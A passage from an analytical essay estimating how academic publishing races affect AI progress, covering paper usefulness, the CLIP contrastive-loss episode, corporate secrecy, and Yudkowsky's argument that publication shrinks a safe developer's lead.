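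A second assumption is that racing makes academics more useful. Racing makes them write more papers, but the audits of recommender systems and metric learning suggest that many papers add little, and SOTA-chasing by definition leaves companies almost nothing to adopt. Suppose a group of academics would write 100 papers a year without a race, 50 percent of them useful, and 150 with one, 30 percent of them useful. They would produce 50 useful papers without the race and 45 with it. Stopping the race would then increase academic progress by 11 percent and, with the other low values, bring AI forward by about two days a year.

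Khandelwal and colleagues describe how the field lost time after OpenAI released CLIP, a 2021 model that links pictures to text. CLIP performed very well, and researchers at first credited its contrastive loss, which is related to the method in the metric learning audit. About three years later, more careful experiments showed that the loss had been given too much credit. Khandelwal and colleagues think the field settled on one approach too early as a result. The mistake began with a company's model, but academics could have corrected it sooner if more of them had run controlled comparisons.

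### Secrecy

Barnett could study only models whose developers publish their methods, and the leading American companies reveal much less. Cotra and colleagues analyzed a rare exception, OpenAI's figures for how well 13 of its models predict text after pretraining. This measure has improved about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. The speedup probably came from inside the company, since academic research did not suddenly become seven times as productive. The speedup could reflect more compute or better data as well as better algorithms. According to Radar Digital, measures of the models' abilities did not show as large a speedup. If companies keep making discoveries they do not share, academic research will contribute less to frontier models, and academic racing will have less effect.

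Published methods matter more to companies that are behind, since they cannot see the leaders' secrets. This effect is closer to Yudkowsky's main fear in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. He expects that if researchers keep publishing until AGI is obviously near, almost everything needed to build it will already be public. A second group would then need only about three months more than the first, leaving the first no time to make its system safe. The table measures only how fast the leader moves, not how much publishing narrows the gap. A university paper with free code, like FlashAttention's, helps the followers at least as much as the leader.

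The delays in the table are also modest by Yudkowsky's standard. Over ten years, they total two months at the low estimate and about 15 months at the high estimate of 46 days a year. When a participant in the chat suggested slowing research by making the public afraid of it, Yudkowsky asked what good a delay of three months or even two years would do if everyone died at the end. He wanted less publication mainly so that a careful developer who learned how to make AGI safe would have time to do it before others caught up.
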